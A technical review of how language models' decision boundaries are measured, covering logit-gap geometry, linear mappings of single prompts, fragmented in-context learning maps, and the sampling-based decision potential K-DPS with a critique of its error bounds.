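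On the circle, each token shares a border only with its two neighbours. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a single set of weights can let every group of k tokens split all the probability equally if and only if the vectors have at least 2k dimensions. A model therefore needs at least four dimensions for every pair of tokens to share a border. With 2,560 dimensions, every group of up to 1,280 tokens could share one.

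### How close real text comes to the boundary

Brett measured the gap between the top two logits at 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base the median gap was 1.03 nats, which makes the top token about 2.8 times as probable as the runner-up. The gap was below 0.5 nats at 30 per cent of positions and below 0.065 at 5 per cent. In six smaller models that Mabrok studied, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, the median gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 nats. The models also differ in design and vocabulary, so size may not be the only reason for their smaller gaps.

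Both researchers call these gaps Voronoi margins but don't divide them by ‖wₘ − wₙ‖, so two positions with the same margin can be at different distances from the boundary.

Mabrok predicts that the share of positions with a gap below a small threshold grows in proportion to the threshold, and both sets of measurements fit this well. But the fit is weak evidence for the theory behind the prediction, because almost any smooth distribution of gaps would produce the same pattern near zero, as long as gaps close to zero are neither missing nor unusually common.

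Rounding limits how precisely anyone can locate the boundary. Qwen3.5-4B-Base normally computes in a 16-bit number format, in which neighbouring logit values are about 0.008 to 0.06 apart. In that format, Brett's measurements had only 223 different values. Recomputing the last step with 32-bit numbers increased that to 238,399. An exact tie in the model's normal output may therefore disappear at higher precision.

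Brett also tried to widen the gaps by training the model for another 200 steps with an added objective that pushed the leading tokens apart. One version raised the median gap by 28 per cent while average scores on standard benchmarks stayed flat. The top token became correct at about 16,300 positions and stopped being correct at about 5,300. Brett counted these changes on the training text, and every run also included ordinary next-token training. Without a run that used only ordinary training, it is unclear how many of the corrections came from the added objective. However, the gaps widened as Brett gave that objective more weight, so a model's confidence gaps can grow considerably without a gain in average benchmark scores.

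The geometry is informative only at the end of the network. When Brett applied the last layer's token vectors to the outputs of earlier layers, the gaps were close to zero in layers 4 to 20 of 32. Layers 24 to 28 often still looked ambiguous at positions that the model eventually got right. Wide gaps coincided with good predictions only in the last two layers.

### From the last layer back to the prompt

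The model computes the last-layer vector from the prompt through dozens of nonlinear steps, so regions that are simple in the last-layer space can be bent or split in the input space. Suppose the input is a single number x, the last-layer vector is h = (x², 1), and tokens m and n have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the last-layer space, the region of m is a half-plane. In terms of x, m scores higher than n when x is above 1 or below −1, so its region has two separate pieces with the region of n between them.

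Regions of prompts can be split in the same way. Two prompts may have the same top token even though every chain of small edits between them passes through prompts with a different top token. Convexity doesn't carry over either, and it is hard to define for typed text because there is no prompt halfway between two sentences.

Prompts also reach only part of the last-layer space. Normalisation, which rescales vectors, keeps the last-layer vectors within a fixed size, a fact used in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024). Mabrok estimates that the number of independent directions in which vectors vary inside the six smaller models is only 1 to 3 per cent of the number of dimensions in the space. A token may therefore have a region that no prompt reaches. The test by Grivas and colleagues can't detect this, because it examines the last layer on its own.

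The distance in the last layer also doesn't give the number of edits needed to change the answer. If an edit moves h by a vector δ, the gap between m and n changes by (wₘ − wₙ) · δ. In the earlier example with only m and n, a move from (3, 1) to (13, 11) leaves the gap at 2 because it runs parallel to the boundary. That move covers about 14 units, while a move of 1.5 units straight towards the boundary would cross it. Finding out how an edit moves h requires running the model on the edited prompt.

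### An exact linear description of one prompt

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, replaces the whole nonlinear calculation with a linear one for a single prompt. Many operations in a language model multiply their input by a factor that itself depends on the input. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread, activation functions multiply each number by a gate, and attention mixes information from different tokens using weights that it computes from those tokens. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records these factors and holds them constant. Everything that remains is linear, so the last-layer vector becomes a sum with one matrix Jᵢ for each input vector xᵢ:

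h = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

This sum reproduces the original output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models including Qwen 3 with 14 billion weights. Computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 20 seconds on that model.

Substituting the sum into the boundary equation splits the gap between m and n into one contribution from each input token, (wₘ − wₙ) · Jᵢxᵢ, plus the difference between the biases. The matrices also contain information about the competing tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a Llama 3.2 model gave "most" the highest probability. When Golden converted the matrices' strongest output directions into tokens, those tokens included both "most" and "first", another plausible continuation.

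But the matrices don't describe what happens when the prompt changes. For example, if we hold one factor of f(x) = x × x constant at 3, we get the linear function 3x. This gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Its slope is 3, while the derivative of f at x = 3 is 6, so it doesn't correctly predict the effect of even a very small change.

The first version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) described the models as locally linear, though it warned that the match fails a short distance away. The revised version calls them "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate. This limitation is serious for locating a decision boundary, because the boundary depends on what the model does with other prompts, and each of those has its own set of matrices. Golden considers the limitation minor because real prompts correspond only to scattered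 points in the space of input vectors. Surrogates fitted from outputs alone are less exact at the original prompt, but they use the model's outputs for neighbouring prompts.

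## What do the boundaries look like when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt?

A language model can often do a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples help determine where the boundary lies, so the same model can have a different boundary for each set of examples. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Zhao and colleagues presented what appear to be the first direct pictures of these boundaries. They treated the model and its examples together as a single classifier and mapped its decision regions. The regions were broken into pieces, even for tasks where a straight line can separate the classes.

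### How to draw one map

The prompt starts with an instruction to predict the label of a pair of numbers and to answer only "Foo" or "Bar". It then lists an equal number of examples for each label, such as "64 24" labelled "Bar" and "96 49" labelled "Foo", and ends with an unlabelled pair.

Zhao and colleagues used scikit-learn, a standard Python library, to generate the pairs for three tasks. In the linear task, the two classes form clusters on either side of a straight line. In the circle task, one class forms a small circle inside a larger circle formed by the other, and in the moon task the classes form two interlocking half circles. No straight line separates the classes in the circle and moon tasks.

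The 50-by-50 grid covers the rectangle between the lowest and highest values in the examples. If the examples ran from 0 to 98, neighbouring values would be 2 apart. Each of the 2,500 points needs its own prompt, which repeats all the examples and changes only the final pair. To label each point, the experimenters used label-restricted prediction for open models and the generated token for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They coloured each point by its label. Separately, they measured accuracy on 100 new pairs from the same task.

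### Fragments on an easy task

With 128 examples of the linear task, all six models in the main comparison had fragmented regions, including GPT-4o, the most capable. A support vector machine, a classical method, produced a smooth boundary from fewer examples. The open models had between 1.3 and 13 billion weights, and their size had no clear relation to how smooth the boundary looked. Larger models tended to be more accurate, though, and the smallest was often the least accurate.

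Adding examples to the prompt also improved accuracy, but it did not remove the fragments. Zhao and colleagues mapped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 8 to 256 examples, and its decision regions stayed fragmented throughout that range. The accuracy of Llama 3 and Mistral models of similar size rose with more examples about as fast as that of a support vector machine and a small neural network.

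A model can be highly accurate and still have a fragmented map. Suppose it gives the wrong label to 5 per cent of the 2,500 grid points. The map looks smooth if those 125 points form a thin strip along the true boundary, which only shifts the boundary slightly, but it has up to 125 islands if they are scattered one by one. The accuracy test also uses pairs from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid gives equal weight to empty corners of the rectangle, so a model can be unreliable in those corners without losing accuracy on the test.

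### Order, label names and precision

The map also depends on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter to the task, such as the order of the examples. When Zhao and colleagues put the same 32 examples into five different orders, Llama 3's boundary changed each time. A map therefore shows the boundary for only one order, and some of its fragments may not appear in another.

Label names had an effect too. When the experimenters swapped the names, so that the "Foo" class became "Bar" and the other way round, some predictions flipped to the other class. A preference for one of the words would produce this effect. Suppose the examples favour class 1 at some point by s nats, and the model also favours the word "Foo" by b nats regardless of the examples. The gap in favour of class 1 is then

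s + b if class 1 is called "Foo", and s − b if it is called "Bar".

With s = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the gap is 0.8 under one naming and −0.2 under the other, so the point changes class. Averaging the two gaps cancels the preference and leaves 0.3. A constant preference only shifts the boundary to a different level of s, so it can't create islands unless s itself rises and falls irregularly across the grid. A real preference may also vary from point to point.

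Numerical precision also affected the boundaries. The open models ran in 8-bit form, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. Reducing Llama 2 to 4 bits switched the areas around some examples of one class to the other class. Most of the changes were in places where the 8-bit model had given each label a probability of about 50 per cent.

### Making the regions smoother

Training a model on the very examples in the prompt did not help. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 128 examples, and the boundary stayed irregular. (Their main text says that the model was Llama 3, while the pictures in their appendix are labelled Llama 2.)

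Training on many other tasks worked better. The training set had 1,000 classification tasks with linear, circle or moon boundaries and 256 points each. The model read between 8 and 128 labelled points from a task and learned to predict the labels of the rest. The test tasks had the same three shapes but different settings, such as clusters that were closer together and moons that were noisier. After training, the models had visibly smoother boundaries on these new tasks. A Llama 3 model trained only on linear tasks with two classes also improved on circles, moons and tasks with three or four classes.

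Training the attention layers or the input embeddings made the boundary smoother, while training only the output layer had much less effect. This may be because, with two labels, the boundary in the last-layer space is a single flat surface, and training the output layer can only move that surface. The same surface is used for every task and every set of examples. If the earlier layers place neighbouring grid points irregularly on both sides of it, moving it is unlikely to make the boundary on the grid smooth.

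A variant of the experiment is consistent with this. The experimenters froze the main body of the model and attached small new networks to read the numbers or produce the label. A new input network, which received the numbers as values instead of text, gave a smoother boundary than a new output network alone.

They also trained small transformers from scratch, with 0.1 to 9.7 million weights, using a design made for this kind of prediction. These produced smooth boundaries on the moon task, and the smaller ones generalised better. So fragmented boundaries aren't an inevitable result of the transformer, the general design behind current language models.

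*MachineLearningLM* (2025) is a later example of further training for in-context learning. It reports accuracy on tabular data, which doesn't show whether the boundaries also became smoother.

Another remedy changes the examples and leaves the weights alone. Zhao and colleagues mapped the boundary, found the points where the model was least certain, and added some of them to the prompt with their correct labels. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for two labels is

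−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of one label. Entropy is highest, about 0.69 nats, when p is 0.5, and falls to about 0.33 when p is 0.9. With only two labels, the most uncertain points are therefore those with the smallest confidence gaps. The experimenters also kept the chosen points apart from one another, so that they did not all come from one spot.

As the number of examples grew from 32 to 256, the boundary became smoother and the accuracy higher than when examples were added at random. But each round required mapping the boundary again, and the correct labels came from a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) that already solved the task perfectly. Someone with such a classifier has little need for the language model's answers. The result is more useful as evidence that examples near the boundary help more than examples far from it, as they do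 in many classical methods.

### Do the fragments come from rounding?

None of the open models were mapped at full precision, so it isn't clear how many fragments came from the 8-bit weights. Switching to 4 bits changed some labels, but that doesn't show that higher precision would remove the islands.

Rounding can fragment a boundary at a very small scale. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, started from the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embedding until the two leading tokens were almost tied. They then moved the embedding in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ across three squares, each 2 × 10⁻⁸ wide, and recorded which of the two tokens led. Each square had between 779 and 866 separate regions, and 15 to 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points had different leading tokens. A single straight boundary on a grid of that size would separate at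 most about 0.5 per cent of the pairs.

Changing a number in a prompt moves the embedding much further than that. Islam and colleagues found that the effect of larger input changes outweighs the rounding errors. On the 2024 maps, rounding errors could decide a label only where the two labels were almost tied. Storing weights in 8 bits, by contrast, replaces the model's function with a slightly different one over the whole grid.

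A map of labels also does not show how close each decision was. Suppose the confidence gap between the two labels rises steadily from −1 to 1 nats along a row of 50 grid points. An irregular disturbance of up to 0.2 nats can then flip only about ten points in the middle. If the gap rises only from −0.2 to 0.2, the same disturbance can flip points anywhere in the row, so the map could look fragmented even though the model has a weak but correct trend. A map of the confidence gap would distinguish this model from one with strong and erratic preferences.

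For the same reason, fragments in the labels don't contradict theories in which the model's internal vectors vary smoothly. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) argue in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* that in-context learning favours smooth internal representations and resists rapidly varying noise. A label records only which side of the boundary a vector is on, so when the vector is close to the boundary, a small variation can change the label.

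### Do they come from the way the model reads numbers?

Neighbouring numbers on the grid can have quite different tokens. If the model responds partly to digits as symbols, its label could change abruptly where a digit changes, for instance between 49 and 50. The boundary would then have straight breaks along particular rows and columns.

The smoother results with a numerical input network fit this explanation, but that network was also trained on classification tasks, which could also explain the smoothness. A more direct test would add the same constant to every number in the prompt. This would change the digits but keep the arrangement of the points, so if the fragments moved relative to the points, they would depend at least partly on the digits. No published study seems to have reported this test on such maps.

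The closest evidence comes from *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026). Rounding the numbers in 11 data sets to one, four or eight decimal places hardly changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so long strings of decimals are unlikely to explain its errors on those tables. But the data sets had 4 to 60 features instead of two, the study measured accuracy rather than smoothness, and the model still receives rounded numbers as tokens.

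The prompt format is harder to rule out. Since the order of the examples and the label names both affected the boundary, other choices, such as the wording of the instruction, could too. Averaging the confidence gaps over many orders and both namings would show which fragments persist. Those fragments are better evidence of how the model generalises from the examples than a fragment that appears under only one order, which reflects that particular prompt.

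### Measuring smoothness

Zhao and colleagues judged the smoothness of the boundaries by eye, which is enough to tell a clean line from scattered patches, but not to rank six models or detect a weak effect of model size. They found "no clear correlation" between size and smoothness, which could mean that the two are unrelated or that visual comparison is too coarse to show a relation.

Two measures from Islam and colleagues would also suit these maps: the share of neighbouring pairs of points with different labels, and the number of disconnected regions. A 50-by-50 grid has 4,900 neighbouring pairs. A straight boundary through the middle separates between 50 and about 100 of them, or 1 to 2 per cent, and leaves two regions. A one-point island away from the edge and from other islands adds four separated pairs and one region, so 100 such islands raise the share of separated pairs by about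 8 percentage points and the number of regions to 102.

These figures depend on the grid. For a smooth boundary, halving the distance between points roughly halves the share of separated neighbours. If the share stays the same on a finer grid, the boundary has detail that the coarser grid missed. A fair comparison of models would therefore use the same grid and examples for all of them and include classical methods for reference.

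Akata, Voudouris and colleagues measured smoothness in a related task, where the model predicts a number instead of a label (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used Gaussian processes, statistical models that assume nearby inputs have related outputs. Each process has a kernel, which specifies how quickly that relation fades with distance and so how smooth the functions are. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 examples of a function, asked for its value at a new input, and calculated how probable the model's answer was under different kernels.

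For functions of one variable, the answers were most probable under the roughest kernel and least probable under the smoothest. This may not reflect the same preference for irregularity, because rougher kernels allow a wider range of answers and so tend to give a higher probability to any prediction. When Akata and colleagues scored the predictions of a perfectly smooth Gaussian process in the same way, the roughest kernel again gave the highest probability. After a correction for this, smoother kernels fitted the language models better in some cases, although a preference for functions that vary over short distances remained.

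They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, which moved its predictions towards smoother kernels. This adds quantitative support to the earlier visual evidence that training on synthetic tasks can make a model generalise more smoothly. They ran all their models in 4-bit form, so their results also don't show the effect of precision.

### Sentences turned into pairs of numbers

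Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the fragments occur with real language, using six text collections for tasks that included sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and sorting news by topic. Because a sentence has no natural position on a two-dimensional grid, they converted each text into a long vector and reduced it to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method for drawing such vectors on a plane. The maps for Llama 3 again had irregular regions.

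But the prompts contained the coordinates, not the text of the film reviews and news stories. Llama 3 classified pairs of numbers, as in the other tasks, and the texts only provided a new arrangement of points.

The t-SNE projection also causes problems. It is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it can distort larger distances and split one class into several clumps. The best possible map then has several separate regions for that class, so a fragmented result may be right. Most grid points also don't correspond to any sentence, so a boundary between two of them doesn't identify a change of wording that would alter the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that any such projection introduces confounding factors. The experiment extends their finding to less tidy arrangements of points, but it isn't evidence that boundaries between real sentences are fragmented.

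### Maps of a newer model

The 2024 study tested language models from 2023 and 2024, and no published work seems to have repeated it on newer models with the same prompt and grid. Several studies have tested newer models on similar tasks, but they mostly measured accuracy. For example, *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) found that models including GPT-5 were good at classification on small tables when given a few examples, but poor at predicting continuous values.

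Garnelo and Czarnecki come closest to a replication. They mapped Claude Opus 4.6 on a 20-by-20 grid for each of 20 tasks with two features, including moons, circles, spirals and checkerboards. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points. They compared the resulting maps with those of 252 versions of classical methods. The best match, a Gaussian process that relies mainly on nearby examples, gave the same label as Claude at 91.6 per cent of grid points. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest example, agreed at 91.0 per cent. The differences were concentrated near boundaries and in ambiguous areas. Distance-based methods were also the best matches for Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

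This makes the boundary look far less arbitrary than it does in the 2024 pictures. A nearest-neighbour boundary can be jagged and have islands, but each island must contain an example of its own label, because if a point takes its label from an example, so does every point on the straight line between them. Nearest-neighbour labelling can't explain an island with no example inside it, or why the 4-bit Llama 2 gave some points right around an example the opposite label.

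The comparison with 2024 is only rough, because the method also changed in ways that could hide fragments. Grid points were more than two and a half times as far apart, relative to the width of the map, so small islands could fall between them. Claude also labelled 100 points in a single written answer, where each label can depend on the ones before it. Finally, the published maps are majority votes over ten runs with the grid points in different orders, while the 2024 maps of open models had no such averaging. If Claude gave the usual label 80 per cent of the time at every point, independently in each run, one run would have about 80 stray labels among the 400 points, but a majority vote with ties broken at random would have only about 8.

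Voting is reasonable for finding the model's typical answer. But testing whether newer models have smoother boundaries would require running old and new models with the same prompt format and grid, and counting the regions before any averaging.

Tasks with two features may also be unusually easy. Garnelo and Czarnecki took their two-feature tasks and rewrote each point as 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers, each a weighted sum of the original two. The eight classical methods did as well as before or better, but Claude's accuracy fell steeply as the number of columns grew. On the 11 data sets with more features, no classical method agreed with more than 64.8 per cent of Claude's predictions. Replacing a growing share of the classical predictions with the most common label, to imitate a model that increasingly guesses, raised the agreement by less than one percentage point. Distance to the nearest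 examples therefore describes Claude's boundary well with two features, when a grid can display it, but not with the larger numbers of features used in most practical classification.

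## How can the boundary between whole answers be approximated by sampling?

In the grid maps, the model chose between two labels. When every complete answer is a class, there are too many candidates to list and compare. In a preprint from October 2025, revised in May 2026, Liang and colleagues proposed assigning each prompt a number that is zero on the boundary and estimating that number from a sample of the model's answers.

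### The decision potential

For a prompt x, let y₁ be the most probable complete answer and y₂ the second most probable. The decision potential of x is the square of the confidence gap between them:

Φ(x) = (ln P(y₁ | x) − ln P(y₂ | x))²

Suppose a prompt asks whether a library is open on Sunday. The model gives "No." a probability of 0.30, "No, it is closed." 0.24 and "Yes." 0.10. It spreads the remaining 0.36 over other ways of saying no, each below 0.10. The gap between the two most probable answers is ln(0.30/0.24), or about 0.223 nats, and the potential is about 0.05.

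If each prompt is a place on a map and its potential is the height there, the heights form a landscape, which Liang and colleagues call the Decision Potential Surface. The height is zero exactly where the two most probable answers tie, so the prompts at height zero are the sequence-level boundary. This follows directly because the potential restates the definition of the boundary as a single number. The same would hold without squaring the gap, since y₁ is never less probable than y₂ and the plain gap is zero at the same prompts. Squaring only changes the scale, so that a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and a gap of 10 becomes 100.

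At every prompt on a contour at height ε, the log-probabilities of the two most probable answers differ by √ε nats, so the top answer is e^√ε times as probable as the runner-up.

| Height of the contour | Gap in nats | Best answer compared with runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.25 times as probable |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 16 | 4 | 55 times |
| 64 | 8 | about 3,000 times |
| 256 | 16 | about 9 million times |

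Liang and colleagues call the set of prompts below a contour an ε-well. With typed prompts, exact ties are rare, so a well is more useful than the zero contour.

The potential doesn't record which answer leads. Suppose "No." leads by 2 nats at one prompt, and "Yes." leads by 3 after a single edit. The heights are 4 and 9, so neither prompt looks close to the boundary, yet the boundary runs between them. To map the regions, a researcher therefore has to save the text of each best answer along with the height.

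### The algorithm

Computing the exact potential would mean finding the two best answers among all possible texts. K-DPS looks for them in a sample instead. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample K answers independently.
2. Compute the log-probability of each answer under the model's unmodified distribution, with a temperature of 1 and no discarded tokens.
3. Remove duplicates and keep the two answers with the highest log-probabilities.
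4. Square the difference between these log-probabilities.

Repeating this for every prompt in a collection gives the estimated surface.

Sampling is used only to find candidates, so how often each one appears doesn't matter. Ten samples for the library prompt might contain "No." four times and "No, it is closed." once. Estimating the gap from those counts would give ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but the model's probabilities give the correct value of 0.223. Once both of the best answers are in the sample, the estimate is exact and further samples don't change it.

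Ten samples from the unmodified distribution contain both answers about 91 per cent of the time. If "No, it is closed." is missing and the next best answer in the sample is "Yes.", the estimated gap rises to ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the estimated potential rises to 1.21, about 24 times its true value.

The unmodified distribution matters in step 2 because Liang and colleagues draw their samples with top-p (nucleus) sampling at p = 0.9. It rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps to sum to 1. Suppose these tokens had a total probability of 0.95 at one step of the first answer and 0.90 at the same step of the second. Rescaling would shift the gap between the answers by ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054 nats, which is a quarter of the gap in the library example. Scoring with the original logits avoids this shift and adds almost no work, because the model already computes them.

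Greedy decoding can't supply the second answer, because all K runs return the same one, so there is no gap to measure. Top-p sampling can fail in the same way. If the leading token has a probability above 0.9 at every step, top-p sampling at 0.9 discards all other tokens, and even 20,000 samples will be identical. Beam search supplies several candidates but may miss the best two.

### The cost, and a version for single tokens

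For a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of N tokens, Liang and colleagues say K-DPS reduces the number of comparisons per prompt from the order of V^(2N) to K². But it needs only about K comparisons, because one pass through the list finds the two highest values. Nearly all the computation goes into generating the answers. At K = 2,500, which they use for most of their maps, answers of 64 tokens take 160,000 model steps per prompt. Mapping 2,500 prompts, the number of points on the earlier grids, would take 400 million steps, while label-restricted prediction needs one step per prompt.

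The revised preprint adds a token-level version, which defines the potential as the squared gap between the logits of the top two next tokens. This version needs no sampling because a single step of the model gives every token's logit. For example, Brett measured a median gap of 1.03 nats in Wikipedia text, which corresponds to a potential of 1.06.

The token-level version also shows where an answer could have been different. A low potential at the third token means that another token was almost as probable there, but it doesn't show whether choosing that token would have changed the answer's meaning. *Functional Entropy* (2026) describes a similar existing score, *probability margin*, which is the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, averaged over all positions in an answer. Averaging can hide a close decision. If 19 tokens have a gap of 0.9 and one has a gap of zero, the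 average is still 0.855.

### Drawing the surface

Liang and colleagues place the prompts on a plane by using UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to reduce the model's last-layer vector for each prompt to two coordinates. They plot the estimated potential at each point as a height and interpolate between the points.

The heights at the points come from real prompts, but the contours between them depend on the interpolation method. In areas with few prompts, the smoothest of the three methods produced negative heights, which are impossible for a squared number. A zero contour in such an area therefore doesn't show that any prompt there has a tie. Interpolation may also produce no zero contour between the two neighbouring prompts with heights of 4 and 9, even though the answer changes between them.

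In the first version of the preprint, the researchers took the many zero-height contours as a sign that K-DPS captures the boundary. The contours are weak evidence of this because of how they arise. The revised version says that its quantitative conclusions come only from the values at actual prompts.

### Does the estimate settle down?

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, and prompts from collections including a condensed Wikipedia and several sets of instructions for training chatbots. Liang and colleagues increased K from 10 to 20,000, repeated each measurement five times, and used the estimate at K = 20,000 as the reference. The average difference from the reference fell towards zero as K grew. On the prompts they examined, the error relative to the size of the potential was close to zero before K reached 2,500.

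They also measured how often the error exceeded a fixed size. At K = 10,000, it was below 64 with 90 per cent confidence and below 256 with 99 per cent. They argue that even 256 is not excessive, because the potential is a squared quantity, but the effect of an error depends on the true gap. If the gap is 100 nats, the potential is 10,000, and an error of 64 changes the estimated gap by only about 0.3 nats. If the two best answers tie, the same error makes one look about 3,000 times as probable as the other, so an error bound of 64 is too loose for locating the boundary. The small relative errors suggest that the large absolute errors occurred mainly at prompts with high potentials, where they affect the estimated gap less.

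The reference is also an estimate. The first version of the preprint called the values at K = 20,000 the true ones, and the revision more accurately calls them a "high-budget reference". Agreement with the reference shows that the estimate has stopped changing, but both samples could be missing the same improbable answer. For short answers, the search that Yoshida and colleagues used to find the most probable answer may allow an exact check. It could be adapted to find the two most probable answers by dropping a partial answer only once it is less probable than the second most probable complete answer found so far.

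Liang and colleagues also estimated potentials for five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights) on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. This time the reference was the estimate at K = 2,500.

| Model size (weights) | Error at K = 500 | Error at K = 750 | Error at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 240.91 | 105.86 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 160 million | 212.16 | 90.98 | below 10⁻¹³ |
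| 410 million | 213.60 | 99.94 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 billion | 155.98 | 65.48 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 1.4 billion | 160.97 | 66.93 | below 10⁻¹³ |

The two largest models had lower errors than the other three. Liang and colleagues attribute this to larger models concentrating more probability on their best answers, which makes those answers easier to find.

The sudden drop at K = 1,000 is harder to explain. From 500 to 750 samples, the errors fell by a little more than half. If extra samples had kept adding missing answers at a similar rate, the errors at 1,000 would have been around 30 to 50. Instead they fell to zero for all five models, which means that 1,000 and 2,500 samples gave the same gaps. The later samples may have contained few new answers, perhaps because of how the software drew them. Repeating the test with fresh samples for each value of K would show whether 1,000 samples are enough.

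Two smaller checks varied the answer length and the sampling method. With Llama-3.2-1B and the Wikipedia prompts, Liang and colleagues capped answers at 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. The errors were all close to zero, while the potentials were 0.002, 0.72, 0.66, 0.29 and 0.41, respectively. The potentials needn't agree, because changing the cap changes how much of each answer is compared, from the opening at 16 tokens to a longer text at 256, and so defines a different boundary.

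In the comparison of sampling methods, top-p sampling gave a potential of 0.144 and top-k sampling gave 0.25, both with almost no error against the reference. The potentials would be equal if both methods had found the two best answers to the same prompts. So either the prompts differed, or at least one method found the wrong pair of answers despite its tiny reported error.

### When the two best answers are nearly the same

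In the library example, the two leading answers both mean no. With a potential of 0.05, the prompt is almost on a boundary, but crossing it would change only the wording of the top answer.

Liang and colleagues estimated how common such pairs might be by counting the edits needed to turn one of the two best answers into the other, as a share of their length. The average was 15 per cent among prompts with potentials below 0.1 and 32 per cent among all prompts with potentials below 10. They describe the lower range as the most confident and the higher one as nearer the boundary, but by their own definition lower potentials are nearer the boundary, so the competing answers are more alike there. This suggests that some of the near-ties are between two versions of the same answer, although a small edit, such as adding "not", can also change the meaning.

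The revised preprint allows for a filter that removes answers too similar to the best one. In the library example, if a filter removed every other wording of "no", the runner-up would be "Yes." and the potential would rise from 0.05 to 1.21. But the filter discards the probability of the removed answers instead of adding it to "No.", so this still isn't the boundary between meaning classes. Adding it would give "no" a probability of 0.90 and "yes" 0.10, which would make the gap 2.20 nats and the potential 4.83.

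### How it differs from other measures of uncertainty

Researchers already had many ways to score how uncertain a model is about its answer. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) gives the formula for predictive entropy, which in practice researchers compute over a set of sampled answers:

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

The decision potential depends only on the two most probable answers, whereas entropy depends on all of them. If one prompt has two answers with probabilities of 0.5 each and another has 100 answers with probabilities of 0.01 each, both prompts have a potential of zero, but their entropies are 0.69 and 4.6 nats. A high potential also doesn't mean that the model usually gives its most probable answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.02 and 9,800 others have 0.0001 each, the potential is about 28, yet the most probable answer appears in only 2 per cent of samples.

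Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the same formula applied to sampled answers grouped by meaning. For the library prompt, with 0.90 for no and 0.10 for yes, it is 0.33 nats, less than half the maximum for two groups. This is consistent with the model mostly answering no, whereas the unfiltered potential makes the prompt look almost undecided.

A simpler score uses only the probability of the most likely answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that finding this answer exactly requires a search, but greedy decoding approximates it well in practice with little computation. The decision potential also needs a second answer, which greedy decoding doesn't provide. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models often give wrong answers high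 probabilities. The decision potential has the same weakness, since a wrong answer can also have a large lead over the second.

Liang and colleagues describe these scores as heuristics without formal guarantees, whereas K-DPS has bounds on its error. The bounds concern how close the estimate is to the exact potential, not whether the model's answer is correct.

They also argue that other scores treat each answer separately, while K-DPS builds a boundary over a whole distribution of prompts and detects those outside the usual range for each meaning. But the algorithm they define only computes one number per prompt by itself, without using any other prompt or any grouping by meaning. The surface appears only when someone plots the numbers together, and a researcher could plot semantic entropy on the same map.

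Liang and colleagues acknowledge that K-DPS analysis and uncertainty scores have much in common. Both use the model's probabilities to find unreliable outputs, and they suggest using uncertainty scores as a quick filter before K-DPS analysis, which takes more compute. They also expect prompts with high semantic entropy to often lie near a boundary, but give no measurements of this. Testing it would take little compute, because one set of sampled answers is enough to calculate all of these scores. Researchers could then compare how well each score predicts which answers are wrong, or which ones change when someone rewords the prompt.

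No later study seems to have used or revised K-DPS, although its code is public. *DPS* (Liang, 2026), a short summary of the work, suggests that the boundary could help researchers find where models fail, understand adversarial examples and guide alignment training.

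## How good is the sampling approximation?

Liang and colleagues present their error bounds as an advantage of K-DPS over other measures of uncertainty. Three of the four bounds in the revised preprint fail on a simple example. The fourth is correct but can require trillions of samples for long answers. The examples and sample sizes below are new calculations unless a source is named.

### The 1/√K bound

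Theorem 4.7 concerns the difference between the estimated potential, Φ_K(x), and the exact potential, Φ(x). According to the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ − 2ε:

|Φ_K(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ 2R² × √(ln(4/δ) / 2K)

Here R is the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities in the sample, and δ is a failure probability that the researcher chooses. The term ε is (1 − q)ᴷ, where q is the probability of the best answer in the sample. The theorem assumes that the true gap between the two best answers is no larger than R. Because K appears under a square root, four times as many samples would halve the bound.

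Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.5, its second-best 0.0001, and each of 999,800 other answers 0.0000005. The true gap is ln(0.5/0.0001), or 8.52 nats, so the potential is about 72.5. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain the best one, but has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of missing the second-best. One of the very improbable answers is then ranked second in the sample, and the estimated gap is ln(0.5/0.0000005), or 13.82 nats. This gives a potential of about 190.9, about 118 too high.

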